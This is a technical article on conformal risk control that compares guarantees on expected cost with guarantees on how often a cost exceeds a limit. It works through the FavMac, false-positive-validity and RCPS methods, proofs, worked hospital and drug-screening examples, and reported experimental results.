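- E[FP] ≤ k, which they call k-FP validity, and
- P(FP ≤ k) ≥ 1 − ε, which they call (k, δ)-FP validity because they write δ for ε.

The limit on average loss and the limit on violation frequency both average over the calibration data as well as the next input. Statisticians already used these kinds of limit in multiple hypothesis testing, where they are called the per-family error rate and the k-familywise error rate.

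Fisch and colleagues suggest choosing k by dividing the budget for failed tests by the price of one test. A laboratory that can afford to waste $10,000 per search, at $500 per test, would set k = 20. The first guarantee then keeps the expected waste per search within $10,000. With ε = 0.1, the second gives at least a 90 percent probability that the next search wastes no more than $10,000.

Limiting the share of wrong answers in a set works badly when right answers are rare. If the only suitable molecule ranks tenth, a list long enough to include it is 90 percent wrong. Any limit below 90 percent would exclude the molecule, even if the laboratory could easily afford nine failed tests.

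The method has five steps:

1. A trained model estimates the probability that each possible answer is right. The user ranks the answers by this probability and forms nested candidate sets from the top one, the top two, and so on.
2. A second model, a small neural network trained on separate data, gives each candidate set a score. For the first guarantee, the score is the predicted number of false positives. For the second, it is the predicted probability of more than k false positives.
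3. For each calibration input and each cutoff t, the user finds the largest true number of false positives in any candidate set that scores below t. This worst case can only stay the same or rise as t rises.
4. For the second guarantee, the user chooses the largest t at which the worst case is at most k for at least (1 − ε)(n + 1) of the n calibration inputs.
5. For a new input, the user returns the largest candidate set that scores below t.

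The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of either model, because step 4 checks the scores against true labels. If the second model predicted twice as many false positives for every set, the chosen cutoff would also double and the output would stay the same. If its scores were unrelated to the truth, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would usually contain fewer correct labels.

### From counts to costs

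Lin and colleagues replace the number of false positives with a cost and add a value to maximise. Counting false positives is the special case in which every wrong answer has a weight of 1.

The hospital first needs a family of candidate sets for each patient. With K possible diagnoses there are 2^K subsets, which is too many to search unless K is small. FavMac therefore starts from the empty set and adds one diagnosis at a time, always the one with the highest ratio of expected value to expected cost. For a diagnosis with predicted probability p, value v if it is right and cost w if it is wrong, this ratio is

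pv / ((1 − p)w).

If value and cost use the same severity weights, v and w cancel out and the diagnoses enter the set in order of probability, so metastatic cancer at 60 percent enters before diabetes at 50 percent. The far higher cost of a false cancer diagnosis is offset by a proportionally higher value for a correct one.

Each candidate set S then needs a cost proxy, an estimate of its cost that the hospital can compute without knowing the patient's true conditions. The standard choice is the expected cost according to the model:

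Ĉ(S) = sum of (1 − p_k) × w_k over every k in S.

For calibration patients, the hospital also knows the true cost. Suppose one of them has diabetes and heart failure but neither of the other two conditions below. With invented weights and probabilities, the candidate sets are:

| Diagnosis added | Weight | Predicted probability | Proxy for the whole set | True cost of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
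| Diabetes | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Kidney disease | 4 | 60% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Heart failure | 8 | 50% | 5.8 | 4 |
| Metastatic cancer | 25 | 20% | 25.8 | 29 |

For any cutoff t, let C⁺(t) be the highest true cost among the candidate sets whose proxy is below t. With c = 10, this patient is safe at every cutoff up to 25.8, where C⁺ is 4. Any higher cutoff includes the set with metastatic cancer, and C⁺ rises to 29. If a second patient had the same predictions but only diabetes, the true costs would be 0, 4, 12 and 37, and the largest safe cutoff would be 5.8.

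FavMac sets T to the largest t at which at least (1 − ε)(n + 1) of the n calibration patients have a worst-case cost C⁺(t) no greater than c. With n = 999 and ε = 0.1, at least 900 patients must meet this limit, and up to 99 may exceed it.

For a new patient, FavMac keeps the candidate sets whose proxy is below T and returns the one with the highest predicted value. If none qualifies, it returns an empty set. If T were 5, a patient with the predictions in the table would get a set containing diabetes and kidney disease.

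### Why the next patient is probably safe

The proof uses the largest safe cutoff for each calibration patient i, Tᵢ. Since C⁺(t) never falls as t rises, patient i is also safe at every cutoff below Tᵢ. FavMac's rule therefore amounts to setting T to the 900th largest of the 999 values of Tᵢ.

1. The next patient also has a largest safe cutoff, T_new, although the hospital can't compute it without knowing the patient's true conditions.
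2. If the patients are exchangeable, T_new is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values. It is therefore among the 900 largest with a probability of at least 90 percent. (Ties can only help.)
3. If T_new is among the 900 largest, it is at least as large as T.
4. In that case, every candidate set for the next patient with a proxy below T has a true cost of at most c. The set that FavMac returns is one of these.

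This is the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction, applied to largest safe cutoffs instead of prediction errors. It covers every candidate set below T at once, so the hospital may choose among them by any criterion. It also works without a known maximum cost.

The guarantee applies again each time the hospital adds a patient's confirmed diagnoses to the calibration data and recomputes T. For insurers with hundreds of millions of records, Lin and colleagues designed QuantileTree, a search tree that updates the cutoff without rereading all the earlier records.

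### The cutoff for expected cost

To limit the average cost instead, FavMac uses the same candidate sets and proxies but chooses the largest t for which

(C_max + C⁺(t) for patient 1 + … + C⁺(t) for patient n) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where C_max is the highest possible cost. This is the rule from conformal risk control, applied to the worst-case cost C⁺.

Unlike the violation rule, the expected-cost rule accounts for how large the costs are. Suppose that at some cutoff 900 of 999 calibration patients have a worst-case cost of 0, and that C_max is 100. If the other 99 each have a cost of 11, the left-hand side is about 1.2. If they each have a cost of 100, it is 10. With α = 5, the expected-cost rule accepts this cutoff only in the first case. The violation rule with c = 10 and ε = 0.1 accepts it in both cases.

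The expected-cost rule also becomes useless if C_max exceeds α(n + 1), because no cutoff then qualifies, even if every calibration input has zero cost. Fisch and colleagues face this problem when there are very many possible answers. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of five false positives on average, their rule always returns an empty set if there are more than 5,000 possible answers. They therefore consider only the most probable answers for each input (100 in their experiments), which may exclude some correct ones. The violation rule has no C_max term, because a violation counts as 1 however large the cost is.

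Lin and colleagues' proof for the expected-cost rule skips a step. They treat the next patient as interchangeable with the calibration patients at the chosen cutoff, although that cutoff depends only on the calibration patients. The proof of conformal risk control fills this gap by starting from the cutoff one would choose after seeing all n + 1 patients.

### Why more candidate sets can give worse results

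FavMac returns only one set but calibrates on C⁺, the highest true cost among all candidate sets below the cutoff t. It needs this worst case because the cost of the returned set may fall as t rises, since a higher cutoff can admit a set with a higher predicted value but a lower true cost. C⁺ can't fall as t rises, so each patient has a single largest safe cutoff.

For the nested sequence, this precaution has no drawback. Each set contains the previous one, so the largest set below the cutoff has both the highest predicted value and the highest true cost. FavMac returns that set, whose cost is exactly C⁺(T).

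With other families, the worst set can have a much higher cost than the one FavMac returns. Suppose each patient has ten possible diagnoses, each with a weight of 4 and a probability of 60 percent, and that these probabilities are correct and the diagnoses are independent. With c = 10, a set violates the limit if it contains at least three false diagnoses, because their total cost is at least 12.

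In a nested sequence, the set of three diagnoses violates the limit only if all three are false, which has a probability of 0.4³ = 6.4 percent. The set of four violates it with a probability of 17.9 percent. With ε = 0.1 and plenty of calibration data, the hospital can therefore return three diagnoses per patient.

Now suppose the hospital considers all 1,024 subsets. All 120 subsets of three diagnoses have the same proxy, 4.8, so a cutoff admits either all of them or none. The worst of them costs 12 whenever the patient lacks at least three of the ten conditions, which happens 83 percent of the time. The hospital must therefore exclude them all and return only two diagnoses per patient. Two diagnoses can't cost more than 8, so the hospital uses none of its 10 percent allowance for violations. It finds an average of 1.2 true conditions per patient instead of 1.8.

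Lin and colleagues saw this effect with synthetic images that can contain ten different digits. Searching all subsets gave a violation frequency of about 4 percent, when the limit was 10 percent. A larger family may still contain better sets, so the best choice depends on whether those sets make up for the stricter cutoff.

The choice of proxy also affects the results. In its standard form, FavMac uses expected cost as the proxy even when it limits violations. With c = 10, a set that contains only one diagnosis, with a weight of 25 and a probability of 90 percent, violates the limit one time in ten. A set of five diagnoses, each with a weight of 1 and a probability of 50 percent, never violates it. Both sets have an expected cost of 2.5, so they have the same proxy value despite their different risks of violation.

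The proof holds for any proxy, so a hospital could use the predicted probability that the cost exceeds c, as Fisch and colleagues do for false positives. This proxy would separate the two sets if the model predicts the probability well. A more elaborate proxy isn't necessarily better, though. When Lin and colleagues limited how often the number of false positives exceeded a threshold, a trained network similar to the one Fisch and colleagues used gave sets of lower average value than the simple sum did.

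### Using RCPS to limit violations

The hospital can also calibrate the cutoff with the RCPS method of Bates and colleagues. It keeps FavMac's candidate sets and proxies, and sets each patient's loss to 1 for a violation (C⁺(t) > c) and 0 otherwise.

For 0-or-1 losses, the upper confidence bound reduces to a limit on the number of violations in the calibration data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, describe this rule for sets that miss the true answer, and it works in the same way for sets that cost too much. At a fixed cutoff, each patient independently either violates the limit or doesn't, so the number of violations among n patients has a binomial distribution. The rule allows at most m violations, where m is the largest number for which

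P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m ) ≤ δ.

If the true violation frequency at some cutoff is ε, the hospital will therefore see m or fewer violations with probability at most δ. As with any RCPS, the hospital can search for the highest acceptable cutoff because violations never become rarer as the cutoff rises.

With n = 999 and ε = δ = 0.1, the binomial rule allows 87 violations, compared with 99 for FavMac's rule. The table gives the same comparison for three sample sizes, assuming independent patients, no ties among the largest safe cutoffs, and a nested family:

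| Calibration patients | Violations allowed by FavMac | Calibration draws with a true frequency above 10% | Violations allowed by the binomial rule | Calibration draws with a true frequency above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 46% | 5 | 6% |
| 999 | 99 | 49% | 87 | 9% |
| 9,999 | 999 | just under 50% | 961 | just under 10% |

FavMac can return a non-empty set with as few as nine calibration patients, if none of them has a violation. The binomial rule needs at least 22, because with 21 patients and a true violation frequency of 10 percent, the chance of seeing no violations is still above 10 percent.

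The binomial rule also needs independent patients, whereas FavMac's rule only needs exchangeable ones.

Park and colleagues extend the binomial rule to a changed mix of inputs. Suppose a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, but patients with a given record are as likely as before to have each condition. If the hospital knows how much more or less common each kind of record has become, it can randomly discard calibration patients so that the rest match the new mix, then apply the binomial rule to those who remain. If the most over-represented kind of record is now four times as common as before, the hospital keeps about a quarter of its calibration patients on average. If 250 of 1,000 patients remain, the rule allows 18 violations, or 7.2 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the full sample.

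### How much the true frequency varies

FavMac guarantees that the true violation frequency, averaged over calibration draws, is at most ε. If the family is nested and there are no ties, the exact distribution of the true frequency is also known.

If a patient is drawn at random, the share of the population whose largest safe cutoff is below that patient's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. FavMac's cutoff T is the 100th smallest of the 999 calibration values, and the true violation frequency is the share of the population whose largest safe cutoff is below T. The violation frequency therefore has the same distribution as the 100th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(100, 900). The share of patients who stay within the limit then has a Beta(900, 100) distribution.

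Across calibration draws, the true violation frequency has a mean of exactly 10 percent and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. It lies between 8.8 and 11.2 percent in about 80 percent of draws. With 99 calibration patients, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and the frequency exceeds 14 percent in one draw in ten.

If the candidate sets aren't nested, the returned set may cost less than the most costly one, so the true violation frequency may be lower than this. It may also be lower if most patients have no candidate set that costs more than c. More than 90 percent of the calibration patients may then be safe at any cutoff, in which case FavMac admits every candidate set.

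Under the binomial rule with 999 patients, the violation frequency has a Beta(88, 912) distribution, with a mean of 8.8 percent. FavMac with ε = 0.088 would choose the same cutoff, because it would also require 912 safe patients and allow 87 violations. A hospital that wants 90 percent confidence in a 10 percent limit can therefore run FavMac with a limit of 8.8 percent, provided its patients are independent.

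The choice of loss can make a much larger difference. In the example with ten equally likely diagnoses, a violation limit with c = 10 and ε = 0.1 allows three diagnoses per patient. Each extra diagnosis adds 1.6 to the average cost, so a limit of α = 10 on that average allows six, again with plenty of calibration data. About 46 percent of patients then have a cost above 10. An average limit of α = 5 would also allow three diagnoses, but the hospital would need to know how the costs are distributed to choose that limit.

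## How far apart can the two guarantees be, and in which direction?

In the example with ten equally likely diagnoses, limiting the average cost to 10 allowed twice as many diagnoses per patient as limiting costs above 10 to 10 percent of patients. With other costs, the limit on the average can be the stricter one. A few inequalities give the exact range of violation frequencies that a given average allows, and the exact range of averages that a given violation frequency allows. In the examples that follow, c is 10, ε is 0.1 and the highest possible cost, C_max, is 100 unless stated otherwise. Lin and colleagues also use a scale from 0 to 100 and a 10 percent limit on violations in their experiments.

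### When the two limits coincide

If the cost is always 0 or 1 and 0 ≤ c < 1, an input's cost exceeds c exactly when it is 1. The average cost then equals the violation frequency, so α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 are the same limit.

For costs with more than two values, the two guarantees can be compared by ranking the population from the lowest cost to the highest. The average gives every position in the ranking equal weight. Violation control depends only on the cost 90 percent of the way up, called the 90th percentile or 0.9 quantile, because at most 10 percent of inputs cost more than c exactly when this quantile is at most c. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same equivalence to control a quantile with conformal risk control, through the 0-or-1 loss for violations.

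Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantile Risk Control* that a limit on the mean is not enough where the distribution of errors matters. They treat the mean and the percentile as weighted averages of the sorted costs. The mean weights all costs equally, while a percentile puts all the weight on one position. These weights explain why the two limits can diverge in both directions. If the highest 5 percent of costs become ten times as large, the mean can rise a great deal while the 90th percentile stays the same. If the cost at the 90th percentile rises from 9.9 to 10.1, crossing a limit of 10, the violation frequency can go from acceptable to unacceptable while the mean hardly changes.

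### What a limit on the average allows

If the average cost is at most c, the costs of all inputs can't exceed c, because then the average would too. But any share of inputs below 100 percent can exceed it. For example, suppose c is 10. If 99 percent of inputs have a cost of 10.1 and the rest have no cost, the average is 9.999.

Similarly, the laboratory that budgets $10,000 per search for failed tests at $500 each has room for 20 failures per search. If 20 out of every 21 searches had 21 failures and the other had none, the laboratory would meet an average limit of 20. More than 95 percent of its searches would still go over budget, but each by only $500, so a high violation frequency doesn't necessarily mean much harm.

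A limit on the average below c does restrict the violation frequency. Suppose a share V of inputs costs more than c. These inputs alone contribute at least V × c to the average, and the others can't reduce it because costs are never negative. Therefore V × c ≤ R ≤ α, which gives

V ≤ α/c.

This is Markov's inequality. With α = 5 and c = 10, at most half of the inputs can exceed c. To guarantee a violation frequency of at most ε in this way, the user must set α to at most εc, which is 1 in the running example. If α were 1.1, for instance, 10.5 percent of inputs could have a cost of 10.1 and the rest none, for an average of about 1.06.

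The inequality holds for each calibrated predictor, so the violation frequency is bounded in the same sense as R. If R is at most 1 with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws, the violation frequency is at most 10 percent with at least that probability. If only the average of R over the draws is at most 1, the average violation frequency is at most 10 percent.

For most distributions, α = εc is far stricter than necessary. If costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, only about one input in 22,000 costs more than 10, although Markov's inequality allows one in ten. Knowing the maximum cost doesn't improve the bound, because in the worst case the costs that exceed c are only just above it. A limit on the standard deviation can improve the bound. With a mean of 5, Markov's inequality allows half of the inputs to cost more than 10. If the standard deviation is also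 at most 2, Chebyshev's inequality reduces this to 16 percent, since 10 is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But a limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee a limit on the standard deviation.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) applies Markov's inequality to ordinary coverage and reaches a similarly weak bound. If prediction sets contain the true answer 95 percent of the time on average, at least 80 percent of inputs must have a coverage probability of 75 percent or more. For 95 percent of inputs, the same formula guarantees only that coverage is at least zero. Here too, the bound is useless when α is at least c, because α/c is then at least 1.

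### What a limit on violations allows

Violation control restricts the average only if costs have a maximum. Suppose a share V of inputs, at most ε, costs more than c. Each of these costs at most C_max and every other input costs at most c, so

R ≤ (1 − V)c + V × C_max ≤ (1 − ε)c + ε × C_max.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. The average reaches this value if 90 percent of inputs cost exactly 10 and the rest cost 100.

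The same result follows from applying Markov's inequality to each cost's distance below the maximum of 100, as in *Extremal distributions for tail probabilities of sums of iid random variables* (2008). If the average cost is 19, the average distance is 81. An input with a cost of at most 10 has a distance of at least 90, so at most 81/90, or 90 percent, of inputs can have costs this low. If the average is above 19, more than 10 percent of inputs must have costs above c.

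The limit of 19 depends on C_max. With a maximum cost of 1,000, the average could be as high as 109 under the same violation limit. The calibration rule works without a known maximum cost, but if there is no maximum, the average could be infinite.

Together, the two inequalities give the possible averages for each violation frequency. With c = 10 and C_max = 100, they are:

| Violation frequency | Lowest average cost | Highest average cost |
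|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | just above 0.1 | 10.9 |
| 10% | just above 1 | 19 |
| 50% | just above 5 | 55 |
| 99% | just above 9.9 | 99.1 |

Every average in between is also possible, because we can assign one cost to all the violations and another to all the other inputs, then vary the two costs within their ranges.

The inequalities also show when one limit implies the other. If α is at most 1, every predictor that meets the limit on the average also meets the limit on violations. If α is at least 19, every predictor that meets the limit on violations also meets the limit on the average. For any α between 1 and 19, a predictor can meet either limit without meeting the other. Setting α equal to c always puts α in this middle range, because c lies between εc and (1 − ε)c + ε × C_max whenever ε is between 0 and 1.

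### How the shape of the distribution matters

Real costs rarely take only two values. Two standard distributions illustrate less extreme cases, if we ignore the maximum cost for now.

If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of inputs with a cost above x is e^(−x/m). When the mean equals c, the violation frequency is therefore e^(−1), or 36.8 percent, whatever c is.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger σ makes the costs more skewed, with many small costs and a few very large ones. The mean cost is e^(μ + σ²/2). If this equals c, then ln c lies σ/2 standard deviations above μ, so the violation frequency is the share of a bell curve more than σ/2 standard deviations above its centre.

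With a mean of 10 and c = 10, the distributions compare as follows:

| Distribution of costs | Median cost | Share of inputs above 10 | Average cost of those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.9 | 36.8% | 20 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 6.1 | 30.9% | 22 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1.4 | 15.9% | 53 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 0.11 | 6.7% | 140 |

More skew here means fewer but larger violations. With σ = 3, half of the inputs have a cost below 0.12, and the 6.7 percent with a cost above 10 account for more than 90 percent of the total.

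Suppose the user can scale all costs up or down together, without changing σ, and sets them as high as the limit allows. A 10 percent limit on violations would then hold the average to 4.3 for the exponential distribution, 4.6 for the lognormal with σ = 1 and 5.7 for σ = 2, so it is stricter than a limit of 10 on the average. For σ = 3, it would allow an average of 19.3, which can exceed 19 because lognormal costs have no maximum. The limit on the average is the stricter one when σ is above about 2.56.

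More skew sometimes makes violations more frequent. If the mean is 2 and c is still 10, the violation frequency rises from 1.7 percent at σ = 1 to 3.6 percent at σ = 2, then falls to 2.1 percent at σ = 3. When c is far above the mean, costs with little skew rarely exceed c, so frequent violations require some skew.

### Two data sets with opposite results

The calibration rules can also give opposite results on finite samples. Suppose the user chooses a cutoff t between 0 and 10, and each input has a cost of a × t, where a varies between inputs but is never above 10. No cost can then exceed 100. A higher t gives more useful sets, so the user wants the highest t the limit allows. There are 999 calibration inputs, α and c are both 10, and ε and δ are both 0.1.

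These costs rise with t, like the costs of false diagnoses, so the user reverses the direction of t and applies the rules for falling losses.

Data set A has 799 inputs with a = 1 and 200 with a = 4. Their total cost is 1,599t, so the mean is about 1.60t.

- For RCPS with the simple Hoeffding rule, the margin is 3.39 on a scale up to 100. The calibration mean must be below 6.61, so t must be below about 4.13.
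- Expected-cost control requires (100 + 1,599t)/1,000 ≤ 10, which allows t up to 6.19.
- Violation control needs at least 900 inputs with a cost of at most 10. The 799 inputs with a = 1 are not enough, so the inputs with a = 4 must also stay within 10. The highest cutoff is therefore 10/4 = 2.5.

Data set B has 919 inputs with a = 1 and 80 with a = 10. Their costs total 1,719t, a mean of about 1.72t. The same calculations give cutoffs of 3.84 for RCPS and 5.76 for expected-cost control. Violation control requires at least 900 inputs to have a cost of 10 or less. The 919 inputs with a = 1 meet this limit even at the highest cutoff, so the rule allows t = 10.

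| Data set and method | Cutoff t | Mean calibration cost | Calibration inputs above 10 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, RCPS | 4.13 | 6.6 | 20% | 16.5 |
| A, expected-cost control | 6.19 | 9.9 | 20% | 24.8 |
| A, violation control | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0% | 10 |
| B, RCPS | 3.84 | 6.6 | 8% | 38.4 |
| B, expected-cost control | 5.76 | 9.9 | 8% | 57.6 |
| B, violation control | 10 | 17.2 | 8% | 100 |

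Neither guarantee is always stricter. In data set A, both methods that limit the average allow twice the permitted frequency of violations, and violation control needs a lower cutoff. In data set B, violation control allows a mean cost well above 10, and the methods that limit the average need a lower cutoff.

The results differ because the expensive inputs make up 20 percent of data set A but only 8 percent of data set B. The rule allows 10 percent of inputs to exceed a cost of 10, so it puts no limit on the cost of the expensive inputs in B. Data set A has too many expensive inputs for that allowance, so the rule must keep all their costs at 10 or below, even though these costs grow more slowly than in B.

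A single input can therefore greatly change the result of violation control. With 99 inputs at a = 10 and 900 at a = 1, the cutoff is 10 and the mean cost is 18.9, close to the theoretical maximum of 19. If one more input has a = 10 instead of 1, the cutoff falls to 1 and the mean cost to 1.9. Under expected-cost control, the same change lowers the cutoff only from 5.24 to 5.21. Jumps this large require two widely separated groups of inputs. If the multipliers were spread more evenly, one input would usually move the cutoff only slightly.

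### Whether better calibration would close the gap

The simple Hoeffding rule is conservative. The sharper Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which also limits only the mean loss, raises the RCPS cutoff to about 5.13 in data set A and 4.77 in data set B, but the violation frequencies stay at 20 and 8 percent. In A, every cutoff above 2.5 puts all the inputs with a = 4 over the limit, and no cutoff puts the inputs with a = 1 over it. In B, the frequency is 8 percent at every cutoff above 1.

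Expected-cost control is also somewhat stricter than necessary. Its standard rule assumes that the next input could cost 100 at any cutoff, although at t = 6 no input can cost more than 60. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) identifies this fixed maximum as one source of the excess strictness. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) lets the maximum depend on the parameter. With a maximum of 10t, the cutoffs rise only from 6.19 to 6.22 in data set A and from 5.76 to 5.78 in data set B.

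The gap also remains when both guarantees have a confidence level. RCPS has one and FavMac's violation control doesn't, but the binomial rule limits violations with 90 percent confidence, and it allows 87 of them among 999 inputs. Data set A has 200 expensive inputs, which is over that limit, and data set B has 80, which is under it, so the cutoffs remain 2.5 and 10.

A user could instead use the inequalities to get one guarantee from the other, but this lowers the cutoffs considerably. To limit violations to 10 percent through the average, the user must set α = 1. Expected-cost control then gives cutoffs of only 0.56 in data set A and 0.52 in data set B, compared with 2.5 and 10 under direct violation control. The simple Hoeffding rule allows no cutoff above zero, because its margin of 3.39 is larger than α. A higher cutoff would require more than 11,500 calibration inputs.

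Conversely, a user could keep the average below 10 by allowing at most 5 percent of inputs to cost more than 5, since 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75. Violation control with these limits gives cutoffs of 1.25 and 0.5, compared with 6.19 and 5.76 under expected-cost control. The inequalities must hold for every possible distribution, while direct calibration uses the costs in the data. A user who needs both limits can take the lower of the two directly calibrated cutoffs, from RCPS and violation control, which is 2.5 for data set A and 3.84 for data set B.

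## What gap has been measured with continuous costs?

The costs in data sets A and B are invented, and with real costs the two guarantees may differ less, or in only one direction. Lin and colleagues calibrated FavMac for each guarantee on three kinds of data with continuous costs. They did not record how often the sets calibrated to limit the average cost exceeded c, so their results show the gap only indirectly, through the value of the sets. A 2026 study of simulated robots measured both average cost and violation frequency, but its systems were trained to respect a limit rather than calibrated.

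### The FavMac experiments

The first data set consists of synthetic images that Lin and colleagues made by overlaying handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits appears in an image with a probability of 40 percent, and the model has to list the digits present. Each digit's weight is its own value, except that zero has a weight of ten, so wrongly listing a 9 counts nine times as much as wrongly listing a 1.

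The second task uses MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They deleted 30 percent of the diagnosis codes at random, removed the part of the discharge notes that lists diagnoses, and trained a model to recover the missing codes from the rest of the record. The third task uses insurance claims from a North American data provider. The model takes 26 weeks of a patient's claims and predicts which codes will appear in the next 26. Both medical tasks use the severity weights from the US risk scores. They ran each task once with all the reasonably common codes (35 in MIMIC) and once with only ten frequent ones.

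They scaled costs so that the highest possible cost is 100, and tried ten limits, from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Each limit served as α when they limited the average cost, and as c, with ε = 10 percent, when they limited violations. For each of ten random seeds, they drew 3,000 test cases, used the first 1,000 only for calibration, and then predicted the other 2,000 one at a time, adding each to the calibration data afterwards. The published figures are averages over the ten limits.

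Most of these limits are loose for the medical data. The average patient has fewer than one code to find, so nearly every code in a long set is wrong. If all 35 MIMIC codes had the same weight, a limit of 25 would allow almost nine wrong codes per patient.

Both kinds of control came close to their targets. In the runs with repeated seeds, the mean cost of FavMac's default version ranged from 0.08 below the limit to exactly on it. Under violation control, 9.7 to 10.1 percent of inputs exceeded c. A small shortfall in mean cost is expected because, with 1,000 calibration cases, the rule's allowance for the next input lowers the permitted calibration mean by about 0.1. When Lin and colleagues trained on earlier claims and tested on later ones, in a single run with all codes, the mean cost was 0.01 above the limit and 10.0 percent of inputs exceeded c.

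### How much value the sets lost

The value of a set is the total weight of the true answers in it, also on a scale up to 100. These are the results for the default version:

| Data | Value with limited average cost | Value with limited violations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36.65 | 32.37 | 12% |
| MIMIC, ten codes | 2.09 | 1.86 | 11% |
| MIMIC, all codes | 1.59 | 1.51 | 5% |
| Claims, ten codes | 2.08 | 2.02 | 3% |
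| Claims, all codes | 1.24 | 1.21 | 3% |

The medical values are low because so few codes are true. For the digits, even a perfect model could average only about 40, since each digit appears in 40 percent of images. The sets that limit the average loss included about 92 percent of that weight, and the sets that limit how often single inputs exceed a cost included 81 percent. The second kind missed more than twice as much weight, about 7.6 compared with 3.4.

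When Lin and colleagues gave every correct answer the same value but kept the severity-weighted costs, the losses were somewhat smaller, at 10 percent for the digits and between 2 and 6 percent for the medical data. For the claims, the difference between the guarantees is smaller than the variation between seeds. With all codes, for example, the difference is 0.03 and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.06. If each seed used the same patients for both guarantees, much of that variation would cancel when comparing them, but the published significance tests compare methods rather than guarantees. Still, the loss has the same sign in all five rows.

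Nobody reported violation frequency for the runs that limited average cost, but it can be partly inferred from the table. Both guarantees used the same nested sets and the same cost proxy, so a higher cutoff can only add answers, which never lowers value or cost. The higher average value in the runs that limited average cost must therefore come from a higher cutoff at one or more of the ten limits. Violation control picks the highest cutoff at which about 90 percent of calibration cases stay within c, so at any higher cutoff more than about 10 percent exceed it. In each of the five rows, the sets that met the limit on average therefore exceeded it on more than about 10 percent of inputs for at least one value of c, though how far above 10 percent is unknown.

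This gap is in the same direction as in data set A, where violation control was the stricter guarantee. Some individual limits may have behaved like data set B, but an average over ten limits would not show this.

The choice of guarantee mattered much less than the efficiency of the method. On the simpler task of limiting the number of wrong answers, Lin and colleagues also tested a method that tries to keep every wrong answer out of the set. On the full MIMIC data, almost none of that method's sets exceeded the limit, but their average value was 0.14, compared with 1.61 for FavMac under the same 10 percent allowance.

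### Why the loss might differ between data sets

Lin and colleagues don't explain why the loss is four times as large for the digits as for the claims. Their other results suggest some reasons, though no experiment isolates a cause.

Uneven weights are one possible explanation for the gap. When each wrong answer had the same cost, and value still depended on severity, violation control lost only 2.3 percent on the digits, 2.4 percent on MIMIC with ten codes, and between 1.2 and 1.6 percent on the other three. With uneven weights, one heavy wrong answer can push a set over c, so violation control has to be more conservative. This would also explain why it lost more on MIMIC with ten codes than with 35, since each code then makes up a larger share of the possible cost. But violation control lost about 3 percent on the claims with either list of codes, which doesn't fit this explanation.

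Part of the difference may also arise because counts are whole numbers. If the limit is three, a set with exactly three wrong answers meets it, and the next possible cost is four. Violation control can let many inputs have costs exactly at the limit c, whereas severity-weighted costs rarely equal c.

The loss in value also depends on what the extra answers are worth. If a looser cutoff mostly adds codes that are almost never right, costs rise but value hardly changes. This may have happened with the claims, in which case a 3 percent loss in value could accompany a large difference in how often violations occur.

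The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of two cost proxies by Lin and colleagues. On the full claims data, with a limit on the number of wrong answers, they compared a trained neural network with the sum of the predicted error probabilities. Both versions added codes in order of probability. Limiting violations instead of the average cost lowered the value by 23 percent with the network (from 1.18 to 0.91) and by 2 percent with the sum (from 1.19 to 1.17). All four versions stayed close to their limits. A large drop in value can therefore come from a proxy that predicts violations badly, even if the guarantee itself need not lower the value much.

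The order in which codes enter the sets has a similar effect. On MIMIC with ten codes, adding them in order of expected value gave the best sets of any version when the average was limited (2.12) and the worst when violations were limited (1.72). This order favours heavy codes even when they are unlikely. A code with weight 25 and probability 10 percent has an expected value of 2.5, so it enters before a code with weight 1 and probability 80 percent. When the average is limited, low losses elsewhere can offset the frequent mistakes on the heavy code. When violations are limited, each of those mistakes may use up part of the 10 percent allowance.

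### What the FavMac results leave out

Lin and colleagues did not include RCPS in their result tables. They describe how to run it on growing data with their search tree and supply code for it, but report no costs or values. Their results for limiting the average come from expected-cost control, which needs a much smaller margin than RCPS.

The difference would matter most at the low limits. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the simple Hoeffding margin would again be 3.39. At a limit of 5, RCPS would therefore require a calibration mean below 1.6, while expected-cost control allows 4.9. RCPS with this bound might then have returned less valuable sets than violation control, which would reverse their order in the table. At a limit of 50, the margin would make little difference. Tighter bounds would reduce the margin at every limit.

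The other omission prevents readers from seeing the gap in the tables. They give mean cost but no violation frequency for the runs that limit the average, and violation frequency but no mean cost for the runs that limit violations. Anyone with the code and the public data could compute the missing figures for the digits and MIMIC, but not for the claims data, which are proprietary.

### Wrong molecules in drug screening

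Fisch and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on the number of wrong answers in a simulated search for drug molecules. Each search asks for molecules that meet a requirement, such as having property A but not property B. In each of 1,000 trials, they calibrated on 80 percent of the test searches and measured results on the rest.

The table shows the average share of suitable molecules that the lists contained. The limit k applies either to the average number of false positives or to the number in a single search, with ε = 10 percent. In the "network" columns, a trained model scores whole lists. In the "simple score" columns, a list's score depends only on its least probable molecule.

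| Limit k | Network, average limited | Network, violations limited | Simple score, average limited | Simple score, violations limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.1% | 31.6% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| 15 | 59.9% | 55.3% | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 37.4% |
| 35 | 82.5% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 49.1% |

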